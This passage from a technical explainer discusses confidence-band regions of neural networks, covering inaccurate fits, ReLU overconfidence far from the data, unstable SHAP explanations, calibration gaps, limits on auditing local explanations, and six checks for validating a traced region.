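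*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives some evidence of blindness. It scores how much each answer depends on the image by blurring part of the image. Across 15 pairs of models, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40, so different models' answers tended to depend little on the image for the same questions. In the pairs examined in detail, errors were concentrated on questions where both models had low scores. Harmless invariance would not produce this pattern, but difficult questions might cause both the errors and the low scores.

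A better test changes the image so that the correct answer changes too, for instance by removing the object. If the model keeps its original answer, it is ignoring evidence it should use, not just irrelevant detail. When a change only weakens the evidence, confidence provides information that the label doesn't. If a model still answers "yes" to a heavily blurred image but its confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.60, it has responded to the weaker evidence. If its confidence stays between 0.90 and 0.94 when people can no longer see the object, the answer probably didn't depend on the object being visible.

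## When the region misleads as an explanation

A user can draw wrong conclusions from the band region even if a search has found all of it without error. The region describes the network's output, which may differ from what the network is supposed to predict.

### An exact region of an inaccurate network

In the circle experiment, Benfenati and Marta also traced a level curve of a badly trained network, whose loss was still 0.002. The curve through (0.25, 0.25) was egg-shaped instead of circular. The output was 0.141256 along the whole curve, with errors below 10⁻⁶, and smaller steps gave the same curve, so the distortion came from the network rather than the tracing.

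The loss is a mean squared error, so the bad network's typical error is √0.002, or about 0.045, compared with 0.003 for the well-trained network. At the starting point, the exact function is 0.153 and the bad network's output is 0.012 lower. The slope there is 0.108, so if the error varies by 0.012 around the circle, the curve shifts by about 0.11, a third of the radius.

The network that predicts gas temperatures behaved the same way. Its level curve followed an isotherm when the loss was 2·10⁻⁶ (a typical error of about 2 K), but not when it was 1.1·10⁻³ (about 50 K).

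A band of ±0.02 therefore means little if the network's typical error is 0.045. Whether the egg misleads depends on the question. If a bank uses a network this inaccurate to decide on loans, the egg correctly shows which applicants the network treats alike, but not which applicants carry the same risk.

A low loss doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures the fit only where there are data. The network in the parabola experiment had a loss of 3.6·10⁻⁵, yet its level curve was wrong outside the training square. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) explains that infinitely many processes agree on any finite training range, to any fixed tolerance, and disagree arbitrarily outside it. In one of its examples, sin x and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9.

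### Confidence where there are no data

A band region can lie mostly in parts of the input space with no training examples. For one common type of network, confidence there is also high for a purely mechanical reason.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) gave the proof in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The points αx lie on a ray. A ReLU network has finitely many activation regions and each is convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it, and from some point on the ray stays in a single region. There every score is linear:

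zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are constants of that region. The lead of the top class over every other class grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region, and it covers almost every ray, since only exact ties escape it. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant, slows the growth but leaves the limit at 1.

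The region for a confidence band from 0.90 to 1 can therefore contain almost all of such a ray. If the band is 0.90 to 0.94, the ray leaves the region once the confidence passes 0.94, but the region can still be infinite, like the slab in logistic regression.

Sigmoid hidden units cause a different problem, because the confidence settles at a constant far along a ray. Nearly every unit in the first layer settles at 0 or 1 there, and all rays with the same pattern of zeros and ones share the same constant. If that constant is 0.92, the band contains almost every input far out in a whole cone of directions. The ReLU theorem does not automatically carry over to GELU. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

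Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues tested whether networks are still overconfident on them. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 28 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After they moved the pixels back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the data set. They also searched for high-confidence images near noise images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reached an average confidence of 1.000 on all four data sets. None of the images they show from this search looks like a digit or an object.

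Hein and colleagues later trained networks to be unsure about noise and inputs close to it. The same search then reached an average confidence of only 0.16 on MNIST and 0.11 on CIFAR-10; on both, guessing would give 0.10. But when pixel values were not limited, scaling up the input still produced 99.9% confidence.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace fixed weights with normal distributions and average the predictions. For two classes, the averaging changes the logit from z to about

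z / √(1 + πs²/8),

where s² is the variance of the logit. Far from the data, z and s both grow in proportion to the distance, so the ratio settles at a finite value and the confidence stays below 1. Treating only the last layer this way is enough. Suppose its weights are independent, each with a standard deviation equal to the length of the mean weight vector. The limit is then at most 0.83, and no ray can stay between 0.90 and 0.94 for ever. The averaging keeps the 0.5 level in place but moves the others, so a region traced on the original network is not the region of the averaged one.

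The same three researchers improved on their earlier method in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). In the earlier method, the variance grows with the square of the distance, which can still leave the network too confident. Adding infinitely many ReLU features makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, so the prediction approaches complete uncertainty.

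Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) questioned how often the problem occurs in practice. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they tested image and text models on eight data sets with changes such as added noise or a switch from photographs to sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant close to the class frequencies in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants largely determined the output.

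This drop in confidence on unfamiliar inputs helps when a classifier meets them by chance, but it offers little protection to someone tracing a region. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial inputs are an exception, and tracing resembles an adversarial attack. It holds the confidence at 0.92, so the only unfamiliar inputs it keeps are those on which the network's confidence stays high.

The distances need not be extreme. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow, such as the time since a patient's first visit. It also reports that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the observed visits.

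### Same confidence, different reasons

Two inputs in one band region can owe their confidence to different features. Suppose a hospital model estimates the probability of an infection from a patient's fever x₁ and a blood marker x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the logit is

z = 6·max(x₁, x₂) − 2.

A small ReLU network can compute this. The table shows three patients and what happens to the confidence when one of the two values drops to zero.

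| Patient | Fever | Marker | Confidence | Without the fever | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| B | 0 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

All three belong to the same region. Raising A's marker to 0.74 gives C without changing the confidence, and then lowering C's fever gives B. The straight line from A to B leaves the band, since the confidence at its midpoint is 0.55. But the fever alone explains A's result, the marker alone explains B's, and either is enough to explain C's. A doctor who learned only that A and B lie in one region might expect the same treatment to lower both estimates.

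One remedy is to report, along with the region, which features change the confidence at several points within it. Another is to split the input space into regions where the features have similar importance and then measure the importance within each region, as *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) does. In the hospital example, this split would follow the line x₁ = x₂, which cuts the band region in two.

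Importance scores for individual features are less reliable than they look. Amoukou and Brunel show that Shapley values, the quantities SHAP estimates, can give credit to features that have no influence on the output, even when computed exactly. SHAP's estimates also vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and inputs. SHAP's baseline is a random sample of background data, 100 rows in their study, and drawing a different sample can change how the features are ranked.

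In one example, a model confidently rejects a loan application. In the first run, the three main factors are the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the second, they are the savings, the checking account and the credit history. For a transformer built for tabular data, tested on a data set of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller data sets, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

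Hwang and colleagues also compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The explanations of confident predictions were generally more stable, but they still varied a lot, and for several models on the large data set they varied more than those of uncertain predictions. The scores changed little in size, so the explanations probably varied because several features have nearly equal scores and a small change is enough to reorder them. A user who wants to compare reasons across a region should run SHAP several times per input, because a difference between two single runs may not reflect a difference between the inputs.

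### What a confidence of 0.92 is worth

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 92% of the time when its confidence is 0.92. Early studies mostly found neural networks overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report the opposite for newer image classifiers in *Beyond Overconfidence*. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points, mostly because the confidence was too low. The gap was 3.8 points for an older vision transformer. ConvNeXt's gap is almost five times the half-width of a ±0.02 confidence band.

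Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points. With two classes, such a correction changes the confidence assigned to each level set but doesn't move the set. If the temperature is 0.8, the region between 0.90 and 0.94 becomes the region between 0.940 and 0.969, and its shape stays the same. With more classes, the level sets do move. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives two images a confidence of 0.92. For the first image, the remaining 0.08 goes to one other class, and for the second it is split equally among all nine. The same temperature raises the first to 0.955 and the second to 0.973, so a band of ±0.005 can no longer contain both. It is therefore better to recalibrate before tracing the region.

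Recalibration works only on inputs similar to those used to set the temperature. Hekler and colleagues tested it on photographs with blur, noise and other damage. On the most heavily damaged photographs, temperature scaling made the gap for EVA, another recent model, 3.4 points larger than with no correction.

Even when a classifier's confidence is close to correct on average, it can be too high for some inputs and too low for others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) demonstrate this in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* with artificial data in three clusters. The true log-odds are 1 lower than the model's logit in one cluster, equal to it in another, and 1 higher in the third. At a confidence of 0.92, the true probabilities are then 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. If each cluster supplied a third of the inputs at that confidence, the average would be 0.90, and a standard calibration plot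 would look nearly perfect there.

One method learns which inputs have similar calibration errors and averages the errors among neighbours. It recovered a hidden pattern in these errors with a correlation of 0.95. It also found such patterns in many, though not all, combinations of twelve language models and four benchmarks. Equal confidence therefore doesn't imply equal reliability, and a region of nearly equal confidence that runs through several clusters can contain both overconfident and underconfident predictions.

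Calibration tests also provide little evidence about the outer parts of a region, because almost all the test points lie where the training data are. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on two artificial data sets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, most of which lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre. But at distances of 80 to 1,000 units, the ReLU-based methods were at least as certain as they were near the data.

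Directly measuring an accuracy near 92% to within 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 700 labelled inputs from the region. But the region around a single photograph may contain no other real images.

### Can an outsider check the region?

A bank that explains a decision with a region could make the region up. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether an auditor, such as a regulator or a group of customers, could detect this. The auditor can't use the model and sees only a random sample of n real cases, each with its decision and explanation. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. The simplest rule is that every input in the region gets the same decision.

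An explanation fails if the rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the real cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the explanations fail. The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of real cases that any of the regions contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third, unless n exceeds

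c₀ / (t·λ^(1 − c₁t)).

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants and t is the larger of the two errors the auditor is willing to tolerate. For small t, the required sample size is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The result holds even if all the regions are boxes and all the rules are constant. The paper also describes an auditing method whose sample size grows as 1/λ, so the bound can't be improved much.

A sample can test a region only if some of the sampled cases fall inside it. If one real case in a million falls in the region, a sample of a million real cases will contain one such case on average, usually the customer whose decision the region is used to explain.

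Regions become this small quickly as the number of features grows. A box that covers the middle half of the data on each of 30 independent features contains about one case in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a more general example with data on three nested spheres, where the inner and outer spheres belong to one class and the middle one to the other. They consider a linear rule that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere. In d dimensions, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is about one case in 7·10¹³ for d = 30.

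A band region can be larger because it can curve with the data. If the classifier's confidence is constant on the outer sphere, the band region contains that whole sphere and a third of the data. But the user usually receives a box or a thin set of traced points, and both are nearly impossible to audit this way. Even for a large region, a sample can show that two cases have the same confidence but not that a path within the band connects them.

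Someone with access to the model doesn't have to wait for real cases to fall into the region. They can choose inputs inside it and query the model, and the number of queries then doesn't depend on λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also conclude that explanations in high dimensions need an auditor with more access. Permission to query any input is enough to test a region, but tracing a new one also requires gradients, or many more queries to estimate them. The auditor must also be sure that the model they query is the one that makes the decisions. Since the chosen inputs may not resemble the real data, passing such a test shows that the region is faithful to the model, but not that it is relevant to customers.

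### Tests before accepting a region

The model's owner, or an auditor with access to the model, can run six tests on a finished region, each for a different failure.

1. **Re-evaluate every point.** Compute the confidence of each stored point again, and of the midpoints between neighbours. For text and images, use the decoded words or pixels. This exposes drift, errors from projecting points back into range, and decoders that change the prediction.
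2. **Halve the step size δ.** If the outline moves, the steps were too long for the curvature. Newton corrections usually fix this.
3. **Change ε slightly in both directions.** The region should grow or shrink a little. A sudden jump in size exposes a merger or split that depends on an arbitrary choice of ε.
4. **Restart elsewhere.** A search from another point in the region should find the same region, and a difference exposes areas that one of the searches missed. Starting from other real inputs with the same confidence shows whether the band has separate pieces.
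5. **Measure the distance to real data.** Find the nearest training input to each stored point, and compare that distance with the usual distance between a new real input and its nearest training input. Points that are much further away expose extrapolation.
6. **Test random points in the interior.** This exposes holes between the traces.

The fifth test would miss the altered terrier photographs that a network classified as geese, because they were only about two grey levels from real photographs. Comparing the predicted class with the label of the nearest real input catches the altered ones.

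The sixth test follows the same rule as the randomly tested boxes. If n independent random points all pass, then with 95% confidence the failures make up less than about 3/n of the interior, or 1% for 300 points. The points have to come from a definite volume, such as boxes that fill the gaps between traces, and successive steps of a random walk aren't independent. Where even a rare failure would be dangerous, only a certified box is enough.

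The network with the egg-shaped curve could pass all six tests, since its output was constant and smaller steps changed nothing. Detecting a poor fit requires labelled data held out of training, from as close to the region as possible. If the accuracy there differs from the confidence by more than ε, the band is narrower than the network's error, and the user should widen the band or stop reading its limits as probabilities.
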